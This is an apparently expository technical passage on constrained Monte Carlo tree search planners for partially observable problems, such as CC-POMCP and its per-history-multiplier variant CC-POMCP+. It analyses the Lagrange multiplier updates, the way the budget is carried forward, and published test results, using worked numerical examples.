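The pseudocode calls the same routine with the same ĉ at every history in the tree. The routine therefore settles a tie several steps down by comparing the cost from that point onward with ĉ, the budget for the whole plan, and it does not coordinate ties at different histories.

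### What the convergence theorem covers

When λ changes after every simulation, the averages still include results from earlier values of λ. Suppose that, while λ is low, the search runs 1,000 simulations through a root action and follows it with careless decisions, for an average cost of 2. When λ rises, the search begins to follow the same action with safe decisions that have zero cost. After another 1,000 simulations, the action's average cost Q_C is still 1, although the current policy has a cost of 0. With a budget of 0.5, λ keeps rising until the search has run 3,000 safe simulations, even though λ was already high enough when those simulations began.

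Theorem 2 of Lee and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the planner resets the tree after each update of λ and that the number of simulations t between updates grows. It also assumes that the error in the estimated cost of the optimal policy at the current λ is at most M·(log t)/t, for some constant M. Then, with probability one as t grows, the estimated cost is on the same side of the budget as the true cost, unless the true cost is within M·(log t)/t of the budget.

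Suppose the cost estimate is off by at most 0.05 and the budget is 1. If the estimate is 1.2, the true cost is at least 1.15, so raising λ is correct. If the estimate is 1.03, the true cost might be 0.98, in which case raising λ is a mistake. An update can therefore move λ in the wrong direction only when the true cost is already within 0.05 of the budget.

The paper's algorithm keeps one tree throughout the search and updates λ after every simulation, without the resets that the theorem assumes. The theorem therefore describes a slower variant of the planner one would actually run. Resetting would take a lot of computation, because the search would start from an empty tree for every new value of λ.

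The convergence results for tree search don't establish the assumption about cost error. They concern the value that the search maximises, which here is reward minus λ times cost, and a good estimate of that value doesn't imply a good estimate of the cost. At λ = 4.99 in the two-plan example, the scalarised values of the two plans are 0.02 and 0, while their costs are 2 and 0. A search that confuses the plans gets the value wrong by only 0.02 but the cost wrong by 2. At λ = 5 the two values are equal, so there is no single correct cost to converge to. A successful search for the multiplier ends up at λ = 5, so M may have to be very large near there.

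Another reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues objected that nothing guarantees the agent will meet its constraint. The equivalence between a cost limit and a Lagrange multiplier depends on finding an optimal policy, and a search with limited time finds only an approximate one. The objection is correct, and the theorem doesn't address it. The reviewer concluded that the method was not useful where constraints must hold. That goes too far for a model that limits only expected cost, but anyone using the planner has to check its cost by simulation.

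### Carrying the budget into the next step

After the agent acts and receives an observation, it plans again from its new history and needs a new budget. CC-POMCP computes it as

ĉ′ = [ ĉ − π(a|h) c̄(h, a) − Σ π(a′|h) Q_C(h, a′) ] / ( γ π(a|h) )

where a is the action that the agent drew, and the sum runs over the actions a′ that it might have drawn instead. The formula comes from writing the old budget as the expected cost of the mixture. Part of the budget was set aside for the actions not taken, part pays for the average immediate cost of a, and the rest is for what follows a. Dividing by π(a|h) converts this remainder from an amount averaged over the draw into an amount for an agent that has already made it. Dividing by γ undoes one step of discounting.

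In an undiscounted version of the two-plan example, the risky plan incurs its cost after the first step. The planner draws each plan with probability 1/2. If it draws the risky one, the budget rises from 1 to (1 − 0 − ½·0)/½ = 2. If it draws the safe one, the budget falls to (1 − 0 − ½·2)/½ = 0. The average over the draw is still 1. An agent that kept a budget of 1 after drawing the risky plan would try to randomise again and might abandon the plan halfway.

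Doubling the agent's budget after it draws the dangerous option is consistent with the original constraint, which applies before the draw, because its budget drops to zero if it draws the safe plan instead. A designer might still find this behaviour reckless and not want it, even though it meets the budget.

If the linear program has matched ĉ exactly, the formula simplifies to (Q_C(h, a) − c̄(h, a))/γ, so the new budget is the future cost that the search predicted for the chosen action. If the planner chooses a without randomising, the formula becomes (ĉ − c̄(h, a))/γ, and any unused budget carries over. At γ = 0.95, an unused budget of 0.1 grows to about 0.17 after ten steps, because a unit of cost at that point is discounted to about 0.6 units at the start.

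The formula subtracts the average immediate cost, not the cost the agent actually incurred. An agent that takes a 10% risk of one unit of cost therefore loses 0.1 from its budget, whether or not it incurs that cost. This is right for a limit on expected cost, but it means bad luck doesn't make the agent more careful afterwards.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula contains the action but not the observation. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a visible state, a cost limit of 0.5 and no discounting. An action with no immediate cost leads with equal probability to one of two states. In the first, the agent can accept some cost in return for reward, or incur none. In the second, it always incurs a cost of 1. If the agent incurs no cost in the first state, its expected total cost is 0.5, which meets the limit.

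CC-POMCP gives both states a budget of 0.5. It uses the budget in the first state, for an expected cost of 0.5, but cannot avoid a cost of 1 in the second. The total expected cost is ½·0.5 + ½·1 = 0.75, which is 50% over the limit, so Kurečka and colleagues call the rule unsound. A correct rule would give the first state a budget of 0 and the second a budget of 1.

The overrun happens only if some outcome leaves the agent unable to meet the carried-over budget. If the agent could continue from either state at a cost of 0.5 or less, using the same budget in both would keep the total within the limit. It might still waste reward, since one state may offer much more reward per unit of cost than the other.

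Lee and colleagues also describe a second way to revise the budget, which depends on the observation. It follows the tree along the action taken and the observation received, and sets the new budget to the expected cost of the optimal policy from the node reached. In the example this gives the correct values, 0 and 1. But it requires an accurate cost estimate at a node that the search may have visited only a few times. This method also appears only in the text, and the pseudocode uses the formula without the observation.

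### The 2018 tests

Lee and colleagues first ran CC-POMCP on a small synthetic problem with a cost budget of 0.95. They chose this budget because every deterministic policy either exceeds it or earns less reward than the best mixture. With more simulations, CC-POMCP approached the optimal randomised choice of action, while their baseline, which prunes actions whose estimated cost is over budget, approached the best deterministic policy. This is their clearest result because the correct answer is known, and it supports the multiplier updates and the linear program in combination.

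In Rocksample, the Mars rover task on which the leading offline solver had difficulty, a rover crosses an n × n grid with k rocks, collects the good ones and leaves by the right-hand edge. In the constrained version, checking whether a rock is good has a cost of 1, as does any action with a negative reward. The cost budget is also 1, so the rover can make about one early check.

On the version with 3,201 states, the offline solver CALP earned a reward of 12.77 at a cost of 0.78. CC-POMCP earned 11.36 at a cost of 0.79, but needed more than two seconds of search to do so. On the version with 12,544 states, CC-POMCP earned 9.36 at a cost of 0.56, while CALP earned 3.67 and exceeded the cost limit with a cost of 1.20. CALP produced no result on the two larger versions, while CC-POMCP stayed within the limit on a problem with more than seven million states.

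The planner also left most of its budget unused on the version with 247,808 states, where its average cost was 0.09, or 9% of what was allowed. A rover that uses so little has hardly looked at any rocks, and the best policy would probably do more. The result is safe, but it is weak evidence of how well the planner weighs cost against reward.

The first reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper considered Rocksample surprisingly easy for its size. Learning about one rock gives the rover no information about the others, so the task resembles many small problems linked by route planning. The reviewer would have preferred something like oil exploration, where results from one test well help predict the next.

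The last test was the Atari game Pong, with the 1,024 bits of the console's memory as the state. The agent sees this state, so the task is a constrained Markov decision process and doesn't test planning under partial observability. Each rally is worth plus or minus one point, and a game ends when one side leads by 21 points in accumulated reward. The cost per time step is 0 when the paddle is in the central fifth of the screen, 1 in the neighbouring bands and 2 in the outermost bands. The maximum discounted cost is 200, so a budget of 200 imposes no constraint.

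| Budget | Average cost | Average reward | Average score, agent to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 133.00 | 21.00 | 21.0 to 0.0 |
| 100 | 99.88 | 19.27 | 20.7 to 1.4 |
| 50 | 49.95 | 17.88 | 20.7 to 2.8 |
| 30 | 30.40 | −0.07 | 13.2 to 13.2 |
| 20 | 25.36 | −17.80 | 2.2 to 20.1 |

At budgets of 100 and 50, CC-POMCP used almost exactly its full budget and still won easily. Cutting the budget from 100 to 50 lowered its score by 1.4 points, or about 0.03 points per unit of budget. Cutting it from 50 to 30 lowered the score by another 18 points, or about 0.9 per unit. The scores are undiscounted, so these rates are not the multipliers themselves. But they show why no one could have set a sensible multiplier in advance, since the right value at one budget would be badly wrong at another.

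At a budget of 20, the planner overran by 27% and lost almost every game. The budget looks achievable, since a paddle that stayed in the centre would incur no cost, so the search was probably too short or λ hadn't risen far enough. Lee and colleagues say that their planner was "generally respecting the cost constraint", which is fair for four of the five budgets if we overlook the excess of about 1% at 30. The pruning baseline did far worse. At a budget of 50, its average cost was 130, and it lost 21.0 to 0.6.

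### Safe by doing little

Later comparisons were less favourable to CC-POMCP's use of its budget. Kurečka and colleagues tested it against their own planner, T-UCT, which estimates a curve of trade-offs between cost and reward at each node instead of using a single multiplier. They implemented both planners in a common code base and ran each configuration 300 times, on grid mazes with traps and on a model of Manhattan traffic. The agent sees the state in all of these tasks.

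On the small mazes, CC-POMCP met the limit in fewer cases than T-UCT and earned less reward. On the larger tasks it was at least as safe as T-UCT, but only because it avoided anything that might incur a cost. In the Manhattan task, the agent earns a reward for reaching a maintenance point on time and incurs a cost if it accepts a request and arrives late. CC-POMCP turned down almost every request, and its reward was up to ten times lower than T-UCT's.

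Kurečka and colleagues blame the budget revision and the slow convergence of λ. The slow convergence is easy to reproduce in the two-plan example. With step sizes of 1/n and a starting value of 15, λ takes more than 12,000 updates to fall to 5. After 350 updates, about the number of simulations CC-POMCP managed per decision in Manhattan, λ is still about 8.6 and the planner chooses the safe plan. If λ starts at 0, it passes 5 far sooner. A short search can therefore be cautious because of the initial value of λ, which CC-POMCP draws at random.

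*C-MCTS* (2023) attributes the conservatism of earlier planners to a different cause, their reliance on high-variance Monte Carlo cost estimates. It trains a separate cost estimator before the search to address this. High variance matters more when costs are rare and large, because a few simulations either miss the cost or greatly exaggerate it. The two explanations are compatible, since a noisy cost estimate also makes λ noisy, and neither study seems to separate their effects.

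### Continuous actions and observations

Jamgochian and colleagues adapted CC-POMCP to continuous problems by combining its multiplier updates with progressive widening, which caps a node's children at about k·N^α after N visits. For instance, with k = 4 and α = 0.25, a node can have about 13 children after 100 visits and 40 after 10,000.

Double progressive widening applies such a limit twice, first to the number of actions the search considers at a history and then to the number of observations that may follow each action. When the first limit allows another action, the search samples a new one and adds it to the tree. Otherwise, it chooses among the existing actions using Q_R − λQ_C plus the bonus.

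The first planner, CPOMCPOW, extends POMCPOW. Each simulation still follows a single state. When the search passes through an existing node, it draws the next state from the weighted collection of states stored there.

The second, CPFT-DPW, extends Sunberg and Kochenderfer's PFT-DPW (particle filter trees with double progressive widening). Every node holds a fixed number of sampled states, or particles, that together represent a belief. To create a child, the planner simulates all the particles one step forward and reweights them by the observation. It uses the particles' average reward and average cost as the reward and cost for that step.

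The choice affects how noisy the search's estimates of rare costs are. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of incurring a cost of 1. A simulation in CPOMCPOW records either 0 or 1 at that step, usually 0. With 100 particles, a step in CPFT-DPW yields a cost of about 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.014 instead of 0.14. But creating each node takes 100 simulator calls, so the same amount of computation builds a smaller tree.

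Action widening can also disturb the multiplier. Early in the search, the tree has only a few actions, and they may all exceed the cost budget. λ then rises, even if some unsampled action has low cost and high reward, and must fall again after the search finds that action.

### When exploration counts as cost

All of these planners average costs over simulations that include bad actions tried for exploration. In Constrained LightDark, a first step of +5 leaves the agent near 7. A good plan can continue from there at almost no cost, but the search begins by trying all seven actions at each new history. A second step of +10 nearly always takes the agent past 12, and a second step of +5 does so half the time. If the search tries the seven actions equally often, those two alone add (1 + 0.5)/7, or about 0.2, to the estimated cost of the first +5. That is twice the budget of 0.1, before counting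 any further steps or random rollouts.

Exploration distorts reward estimates in the same way, but an unconstrained planner only has to rank actions, so an error that affects them all about equally makes no difference. A constrained planner also compares Q_C(h₀, a) with a fixed limit, ĉ, and a shared error can push the estimate for even the best plan over that limit. The planner then raises λ to correct for mistakes that the agent would never make. The error shrinks as good decisions come to dominate the averages, but with a tight limit and a few seconds of search, it may not shrink soon enough.

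Jamgochian and colleagues therefore tried a more optimistic way of passing costs up the tree, which we can call a minimal-cost backup. When a simulation reaches a history, the planner returns the lowest cost estimate among the actions available there, rather than the cost the simulation incurred from that point on. A high-cost action deep in the tree then no longer raises the cost estimate of the first action, if the search has found a lower-cost alternative. Immediate costs on the way to that history still count in full.

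In a test on the first decision in Constrained LightDark, the change led the search to spend a larger share of its simulations on +5 than it had with ordinary averaging, and lowered its cost estimate for that step. The true cost of a sensible plan that begins with +5 is close to zero, so the lower estimate is more accurate. This is good evidence that exploration had been inflating the estimated cost of the best safe step.

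The same optimism can hide costs, because the lowest-cost continuation may not be the one that produces the reward. In LightDark, an agent that has stepped to 7 can stay there at almost no cost, but it then never reaches the goal. A low estimate therefore shows that a safe continuation exists, but there may be none that is both safe and worthwhile.

Suppose that after a harmless first move the agent can either stop, for no reward and no cost, or go on, for a reward of 10 at a cost of 2. If the search goes on in 80% of its simulations, the first move gets an average reward of 8 but a backed-up cost of 0, taken from the option to stop. No policy achieves both, and with a cost budget of 1 the agent can earn at most 5 on average. The estimated cost at the root stays at 0 however often the search goes on, so λ falls toward zero and the scalarised values favour going on even more. The agent would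 discover the conflict with the budget only at the next decision, when going on is one of the root's own actions and its cost is estimated directly.

Taking a minimum over noisy estimates also introduces a downward bias. Suppose each of seven actions has a 20% chance of incurring a unit of cost, and the search has tried each one five times. There is about a 94% chance that at least one action has shown no cost, and the backup then returns 0 even though every action has an expected cost of 0.2. More simulations at the node correct this, but the nodes deep in the tree, where the backup begins, have the fewest.

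## Why one multiplier can miss the best safe plan

Errors in cost estimates shrink as the search runs longer. Stocco and colleagues argue that a search with one global multiplier also has a separate problem, because a good plan may need to weigh cost differently at the first step than afterwards.

Stocco and colleagues give the example of a small CPOMDP in which the agent receives its reward at the end and has a cost budget of 1. The agent can finish in a cautious belief b₂, where the reward is low, or in a belief b₃, where the reward is high but the cost exceeds the budget. The best outcome within the budget is the belief b₄, which the agent reaches by taking action a₁ and then a₂. They claim that a large λ sends the search to b₂ and a small λ sends it to b₃, so no global λ leads it to b₄. The exploration bonus will make the search try b₄ occasionally, but the search will run most of its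 simulations elsewhere. They argue that the search needs a different strategy after a₁ to concentrate on b₄.

Stocco and colleagues call this kind of search "myopic" because it chooses early actions without allowing for cost to be weighted differently later in the plan. A search can be myopic in this sense however far ahead it looks. The word usually describes a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. Jamgochian (2024), in *Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems*, reports failures of that kind in two robot navigation tasks, where the planners couldn't search deep enough to find out where they were and reach the goal. Instead they wandered, incurring a penalty at every step, to avoid the risk of exceeding the budget.

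In 2022, Jamgochian and colleagues listed the single λ among the limitations of their own planners, because different beliefs may call for different safety considerations. Two of them, Jamgochian and Kochenderfer, later co-wrote the paper with Stocco. Jamgochian adds in his dissertation that a λ high enough to restrain the search in dangerous parts of the tree also applies in the safe parts, which can make the policy overly conservative.

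This seems to conflict with the linear program for CPOMDPs, in which a single λ* is correct at every belief. Whether the two are compatible depends on how large the rewards are and what kind of policy the agent may use.

### A middle plan that no multiplier selects

The following numbers are an invented illustration and do not come from Stocco and colleagues. They extend the earlier two-plan example to a rover at the mouth of a cave, with a cost budget of 1, no discounting and no uncertainty about costs. The rover has three plans:

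- It can stay outside, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. This is the safe plan.
- It can enter and drive all the way through, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 2. This is the risky plan.
- It can enter and turn back halfway, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. This middle plan shares its first action with the risky one.

The table gives each plan's scalarised value, its reward minus λ times its cost. It also has a column for a second version of the example, in which turning back earns 7 instead of 4.

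| λ | Stay outside | Turn back (reward 4) | Turn back (reward 7) | Drive through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 8 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −6 |

With a reward of 4, turning back scores higher than driving through only when λ is above 6, and higher than staying outside only when λ is below 4, so no λ makes it the best plan. It comes closest at λ = 5, where it scores one point less than the other two. The search therefore behaves as Stocco and colleagues describe. When λ is below 5, it favours driving through, which breaks the budget, and when λ is above 5, it favours staying outside, which earns no reward.

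To choose the middle plan, the rover would have to use a λ below 4 at the mouth of the cave and a λ above 6 once inside. The low value makes entering worthwhile, and the high value then makes the rover turn back. A global multiplier rules this out because it has the same value in both places.

If the rover has to commit to one plan, turning back is the best it can do within the budget, and a search with a global λ never finds it. But a CPOMDP also allows randomised policies. As in the two-plan example, a fair coin toss between staying outside and driving through earns 5 on average, one point more than turning back, for the same expected cost. The search skips the middle plan because this mixture is better, so nothing is lost under the formal objective of a CPOMDP.

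If we plot each plan with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis, the mixtures of staying outside and driving through lie on a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 10). At a cost of 1, the line reaches a reward of 5, while the middle plan earns only 4. A global λ can make a plan best, or tied for best, only if no mixture of other plans earns more reward at the same cost. Any plan that a global λ can never select is beaten by some mixture, which is another way of stating strong duality.

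The same rule limits what we can learn from one of Jamgochian's experiments. He ran an unconstrained planner on LightDark with cost built into the reward, using a range of fixed values of λ and 100 simulations for each. He compared the results with those of CPOMCPOW, a constrained planner that adjusts a global λ as it searches. CPOMCPOW's result was on the approximate frontier of best trade-offs between reward and cost, so adjusting λ automatically worked about as well as trying many values by hand. But a fixed λ cannot select a plan below the line either, so if LightDark had such a plan, it would be missing from both sides of the comparison.

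### The same plan with a reward of 7

When turning back earns 7, it lies above the line, and any λ between 3 and 7 selects it. At λ = 5, entering and then turning back is worth 7 − 5 = 2, compared with 0 for staying outside, so the rover takes the risk of entering. Driving on from there would lower the plan's value to 10 − 10 = 0, so the rover turns back under the same λ.

The search for λ is also easier in this version. Turning back uses exactly the budget, so once λ is between 3 and 7, the update is zero and λ stops changing. Turning back therefore meets Lee and colleagues' condition that an optimal policy's cost must equal the budget when λ* is positive, and the rover doesn't have to randomise.

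Stocco and colleagues describe b₄ as having the highest reward within the budget. Among deterministic plans, this is true of turning back in both versions, so it isn't enough to establish their claim. Some global λ selects b₄ if it lies above the line between the cautious and risky outcomes. If it lies below the line, no global λ does, but a randomised policy gets more reward than going to b₄.

The claim also depends on b₄ having some cost. If its cost were zero, even a large λ would not penalise it, so the search would rank it by its reward alone and prefer it to b₂. This is consistent with Stocco and colleagues' remark that a high global multiplier is enough to guide the search safely when the budget allows no cost. Every plan within such a budget has zero cost, so raising λ penalises only the plans that exceed it.

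### What an observation changes

The cave example so far has no observations, but an agent in a POMDP usually learns something as it acts. In the version where turning back earns 4, suppose the rover also has a sensor that works only inside the cave. The sensor shows that the rest of the tunnel is either smooth or rocky, with equal probability. Driving through has a total cost of 0 if the tunnel is smooth and 4 if it is rocky, so the average is still 2.

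The rover can now drive on when the tunnel is smooth and turn back when it is rocky. This plan has an expected reward of ½·10 + ½·4 = 7 and an expected cost of ½·0 + ½·1 = 0.5. It uses the budget well, unlike turning back regardless of the reading. Every λ between 2 and 14 selects this plan, so a single multiplier is enough here.

This plan leaves half the budget unused. The best randomised policy uses the rest by also driving on in a third of the rocky cases, which raises the expected reward to 8 and the expected cost to 1. The correct λ for that policy is 2, the value at which driving on and turning back are equally good in a rocky tunnel.

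The first +5 move in Constrained LightDark is like entering the cave with a sensor, because it brings the agent closer to danger but also gives it a better reading. A plan that starts this way can easily lie above the line between a timid plan and a reckless one, because the agent takes the later risk only when the reading is favourable. It may not if the reading arrives too late or is too noisy to help.

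### When a coin toss is not acceptable

A designer may have good reasons to want the rover to turn back even when that earns only 4. Turning back and the coin toss have the same expected cost, but when the costs are certain, the violation rate is 0% for turning back and 50% for the coin toss. An acceptable average may not reassure a designer who has one rover and one mission.

The strength of this objection depends on where the costs come from. Suppose the only possible damage is an accident with a cost of 10, which happens in 20% of runs if the rover drives through and in 10% if it turns back. The expected costs are still 2 and 1. The coin toss now leads to an accident in 10% of runs (half of 20%), the same violation rate as turning back. The violation rate therefore no longer gives a reason to prefer turning back, and the coin toss earns one point more on average.

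If the designer rules out randomising, or exceeding the safety limit in some runs, the problem with the global multiplier comes from the formulation itself. More simulations won't help, because even with perfect estimates the middle plan never has the highest score. The designer has to formulate a different problem, for instance one that limits the violation rate directly or requires a deterministic policy.

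A designer can also apply the budget again after each step. The recursively constrained POMDP of Ho and colleagues does this, and they prove that it always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the cave, a rover that has already entered would have to keep its expected cost from then on to 1 or less. It could no longer drive through, so turning back would become the optimal plan. The designer would give up one point of expected reward to keep the rover within the budget after it enters.

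### Errors that come from stopping early

Even when randomising is acceptable, a planner with one multiplier can miss the best plan if time runs out while λ is still changing. In the version where turning back earns 7, the planner needs a λ between 3 and 7. With exact cost estimates and step sizes of 1/n, the search reaches that range after 11 updates if λ starts at 0, but takes 1,674 if λ starts at 15.

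If the second search stops after 1,000 updates, λ is still about 7.5, so the rover stays outside and earns nothing. A single λ of 5 would have earned it 7. A better starting value or a larger step size would fix this failure, although it looks like the one that Stocco and colleagues describe. While λ is high, the search also sends few simulations into the cave, so it learns little about the value of turning back.

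With a reward of 4, λ approaches 5 and keeps crossing it. The search alternates between staying outside, the cautious outcome, and driving through, the risky one. It rarely tries turning back, which lies between them. Stocco and colleagues warn about this pattern of visits, but here it is correct because the best policy is a mixture of the cautious and risky outcomes. We therefore can't tell from visit counts alone that a search has gone wrong. We also need to know whether a mixture beats the plan it rarely tries.

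CC-POMCP keeps old averages while λ changes, which can also make the search reject the middle plan even at a λ where that plan is best. As an example, we can reuse the version with a reward of 7, starting at λ = 0 and raising λ after each simulation by a tenth of the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the budget. For simplicity, we assume no exploration or noise, and that the search already knows the value of each choice inside the cave.

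For the first 30 simulations the rover enters and drives through, at a cost of 2, and λ climbs to 3. From then on the rover enters and turns back, so each new simulation has a cost of 1 and meets the budget. But the average cost of entering still includes the first 30 simulations, so it falls only gradually from 2 towards 1 and λ keeps rising.

After 80 simulations, λ is about 5.9. Entering has an average reward of about 8.1 and an average cost of about 1.4, so its score is just below zero and the search switches to staying outside. But at that λ, entering and turning back is actually worth 7 − 5.9 = 1.1. If the planner had discarded the old averages when λ reached 3, the estimated cost would have been exactly 1 and λ would have stayed at 3.

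Stocco and colleagues stress another source of error, which is that the search updates the multiplier using only the cost at the root. This is correct when the values are exact, because the budget applies to the whole plan. But in an unfinished search, a bad estimate in one branch can change decisions in another.

For example, a first move might lead to familiar ground with probability 0.9 and to unfamiliar ground with probability 0.1. On familiar ground, the search has found a plan with a reward of 7 and a cost of 0.5. On unfamiliar ground, the agent could stop at no cost, but the first few random rollouts give an estimated cost of 10. The estimated cost at the root is 0.9·0.5 + 0.1·10 = 1.45, which exceeds a budget of 1, so λ rises. If λ passes 14, the search will abandon the good plan on familiar ground too. Following that plan on familiar ground and stopping on unfamiliar ground would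 cost only 0.45. But only a tenth of the simulations that take this first move reach unfamiliar ground, so the search is slow to find that stopping there has no cost.

This helps explain Jamgochian's concern about safe parts of the tree. If the agent can't incur any cost in a subtree, and the search estimates this correctly, λ multiplies zero there and has no effect. If the subtree has small costs, the optimal policy applies λ* to them as it does elsewhere. A global multiplier makes the agent too cautious in a safe subtree only when λ is higher than λ* or the search overestimates the subtree's cost.

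More simulations reduce all of these errors if the step sizes are suitable and the planner lets old averages fade or discards them. They don't fix the way CC-POMCP breaks ties at later histories, but a planner could correct that defect in the algorithm while keeping one λ.

Jamgochian and colleagues' LightDark test of the minimal-cost backup gives some evidence about which of these explanations matters in practice. Jamgochian's dissertation reports the figures, averaged over 50 searches from the initial belief. When the search ignored cost, it valued a first step of +10 about 2 points above +5. The true expected cost is about half a unit for +10 and almost zero for a sensible plan that begins with +5, so a λ somewhat above 4 should make +5 the better choice, and raising λ further would barely lower the value of +5. This calculation is rough, because a search that ignores cost also ignores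 it in the steps after +5, but it suggests that a search with a single multiplier can select +5.

The unconstrained search valued a first step of +5 at 2.3 points more than +1. With ordinary averaging, the constrained search estimated costs of 0.18 for +1 and 0.32 for +5, both well over the budget of 0.1, and +1 came out ahead by 0.2 points. With the minimal-cost backup, both estimated costs fell to zero and +5 led by 2.8 points. Each constrained search used one global λ, so for this first decision, changing how the search estimated cost was enough to restore the preference for +5.

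## Giving each history its own multiplier

Stocco and colleagues change the multiplier instead of the cost estimates. Their planner, CC-POMCP+, stores a separate multiplier λ(h) at every history in the search tree and adjusts it using the cost of the subtree below. They call this recursive dual ascent because the planner applies the same update at every level of the tree. The update also requires a budget for every history, which the planner computes as it descends the tree.

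### One simulation in CC-POMCP+

Each simulation begins at the root with a state drawn from the belief and the full budget ĉ. At a history h with a remaining budget of ĉ(h), the planner does the following:

1. If h is not yet in the tree, add it, copy the multiplier of its parent history into λ(h), and run a rollout. The multiplier λ(h) gets its first update on the next visit.
2. If h is already in the tree, choose the action with the highest Q_R(h, a) − λ(h)Q_C(h, a) + κ√( log N(h) / N(h, a) ), mixing actions that are nearly tied.
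3. Simulate the action a, receive an observation o, and continue from the new history hao with a remaining budget of ĉ(hao) = (ĉ(h) − c̄(h, a))/γ, where c̄(h, a) is the action's average immediate cost.
4. On the way back up, fold the simulation's reward and cost into the averages for h and a.
5. Set λ(h) ← [ λ(h) + α(Q_C(h, a) − ĉ(h)) ]⁺, where the plus sign means that a negative result becomes zero. The step size α depends on how often the search has visited h.

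For example, if ĉ(h) is 1, the action's average immediate cost is 0.24 and γ is 0.95, the next history gets a budget of 0.76/0.95 = 0.8. CC-POMCP uses the same rule between real steps when it hasn't randomised, and also weights by action probabilities when it has. CC-POMCP+ recalculates the remaining budget on every pass, so the budget changes as the estimate of c̄(h, a) improves.

Stocco and colleagues print a plus before λQ_C in the second step's score, both in their equation and in their algorithm listing. This is almost certainly a misprint. With a plus, a higher cost would raise an action's score, and every overrun would raise λ and increase the scores of costly actions further. Their Lagrangian has a minus, as do the scores in CC-POMCP and CPOMCPOW.

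The listing has two smaller implementation problems. It updates Q_R before increasing the visit count, so it divides by zero on an action's first visit unless the counts start above zero. It also doesn't pass the remaining budget to the routine that mixes near-tied actions, so it is unclear whether that routine should target ĉ or ĉ(h). ĉ(h) seems the natural choice, since CC-POMCP's use of the full ĉ at every history was a defect.

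### Why the root has a second multiplier

The root has a local multiplier, λ(h₀), which guides the search like any other λ(h). The planner also keeps a separate root multiplier, λ, which it uses only to choose the action the agent will take. It adjusts λ with CC-POMCP's update, which responds only to the cost of the root action that currently looks best.

The local update instead uses the cost of whichever action the simulation has just tried, even if it was only exploring. Suppose the budget at some history is 1 and there are three actions. A good one earns 5 at a cost of 0.8, stopping earns nothing at no cost, and a bad one earns nothing at a cost of 10. If the search tries the bad action in 5% of its visits and the good one in the rest, the average push on λ(h), before multiplying by the step size, is

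0.95 · (0.8 − 1) + 0.05 · (10 − 1) = 0.26

This is positive, so λ(h) rises, even though the good action is within budget. Once λ(h) passes 6.25, the good action scores less than stopping and the search starts to avoid it. At the root, the separate multiplier responds only to the good action's cost of 0.8, so it falls to zero and the agent still takes the good action.

Histories deeper in the tree have no such second multiplier, so exploration there can make the search too cautious. This effect should fade in a long search because UCB1 tries bad actions in a shrinking share of visits.

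### Two multipliers in the cave

In the cave example where turning back earns 4, the rover needs a λ below 4 at the mouth to enter and a λ above 6 inside to turn back, so no single λ makes it do both. CC-POMCP+ has a separate multiplier for each place.

To trace how the updates might find these values, suppose entering has no immediate cost, so the remaining budget inside is still 1. (If entering had a cost of 1, the remaining budget would be 0 and turning back would add no cost, so the updates would be the same.) Both multipliers start at 0, and the step size is 0.1. As in the single-multiplier trace, we leave out exploration and noise and assume exact values for the two choices inside.

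| Simulations so far | λ at the mouth | λ inside | Behaviour of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Enters and drives through |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | Alternates between staying outside and driving through |
| About 70 | About 5 | Just above 6 | Starts to turn back whenever it enters |
| 1,000 | About 4.1 | Just above 6 | Enters and turns back about 93% of the time |

In each of the first 50 simulations, the rover drives through. This exceeds the budget by 1 at both places, so both multipliers rise by 0.1 per simulation. Once they reach 5, entering is no better than staying outside, so the search begins to alternate between the two. Staying outside lowers the multiplier at the mouth but doesn't change the one inside, because the search doesn't visit that history. Each further drive through raises the inside multiplier. After it passes 6, the rover turns back instead of driving through. Turning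 back uses exactly the budget, so the inside multiplier stops changing.

The estimates at the mouth take much longer to adjust. The average for entering still includes about 60 early drives, so after 1,000 simulations the estimated cost is about 1.07 instead of 1. The multiplier falls towards 4, and the planner treats entering and staying outside as nearly tied. If the agent had to act then, it would enter with a probability of about 93%, which brings the estimated cost to 1. This probability approaches 100% with more simulations. After entering, the agent searches again with a budget of 1 and turns back.

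Once the search has converged, every run earns 4 at a cost of 1. The mixture of staying outside and driving through earns 5 on average, but half of its runs have a cost of 2. CC-POMCP+ can't find this mixture, because a rover inside the cave has a remaining budget of 1 and driving through has a cost of 2. Local multipliers let the search find the best deterministic plan within the budget, but its expected reward is one point lower than the mixture's.

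A cautious starting value, such as 15, leads to the plan far sooner than a start at 0 because the search never fills the averages with risky drives. The inside history copies a value of about 15 when the search first adds it to the tree, which already favours turning back. The search then stays outside, and the mouth multiplier drops by 0.1 per simulation until it is below 4, after a little over 110 simulations. From then on the rover always enters and turns back.

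In one of their test problems, Stocco and colleagues found that the multiplier settled at a higher value at the root than further down, unlike in the cave. The higher multiplier at the root made the agent gather information before it acted.

### Errors that stay local and errors that spread

Local multipliers have a clearer advantage when one part of the tree has bad cost estimates. In the earlier example, poor rollouts on unfamiliar ground could make a search with a global λ abandon a good plan on familiar ground.

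With local multipliers, the search compares each history's cost with that history's remaining budget. The familiar-ground history has a cost of 0.5 and a remaining budget of about 1, so its multiplier falls towards zero and the search keeps the good plan. Only the unfamiliar-ground history's multiplier increases sharply.

The error still affects the root, where the estimated cost of the first move is 1.45. The root's multiplier therefore rises, and the search may avoid that move for a while. But the averages on familiar ground still reflect a sensible plan, so the search can return to it once the estimates on unfamiliar ground improve.

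Old averages at the root remain a problem. In the version of the cave where turning back earns 7, the multiplier at the mouth changes just as the single multiplier did, and the search still wrongly starts staying outside after 80 simulations. The inside multiplier stays near 3, but this doesn't help, because the mistake comes from the root's old average for entering. In a deeper tree this can happen at every level, since each parent's averages include simulations from when the choices at its children were still changing.

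### When the remaining budget cannot be met

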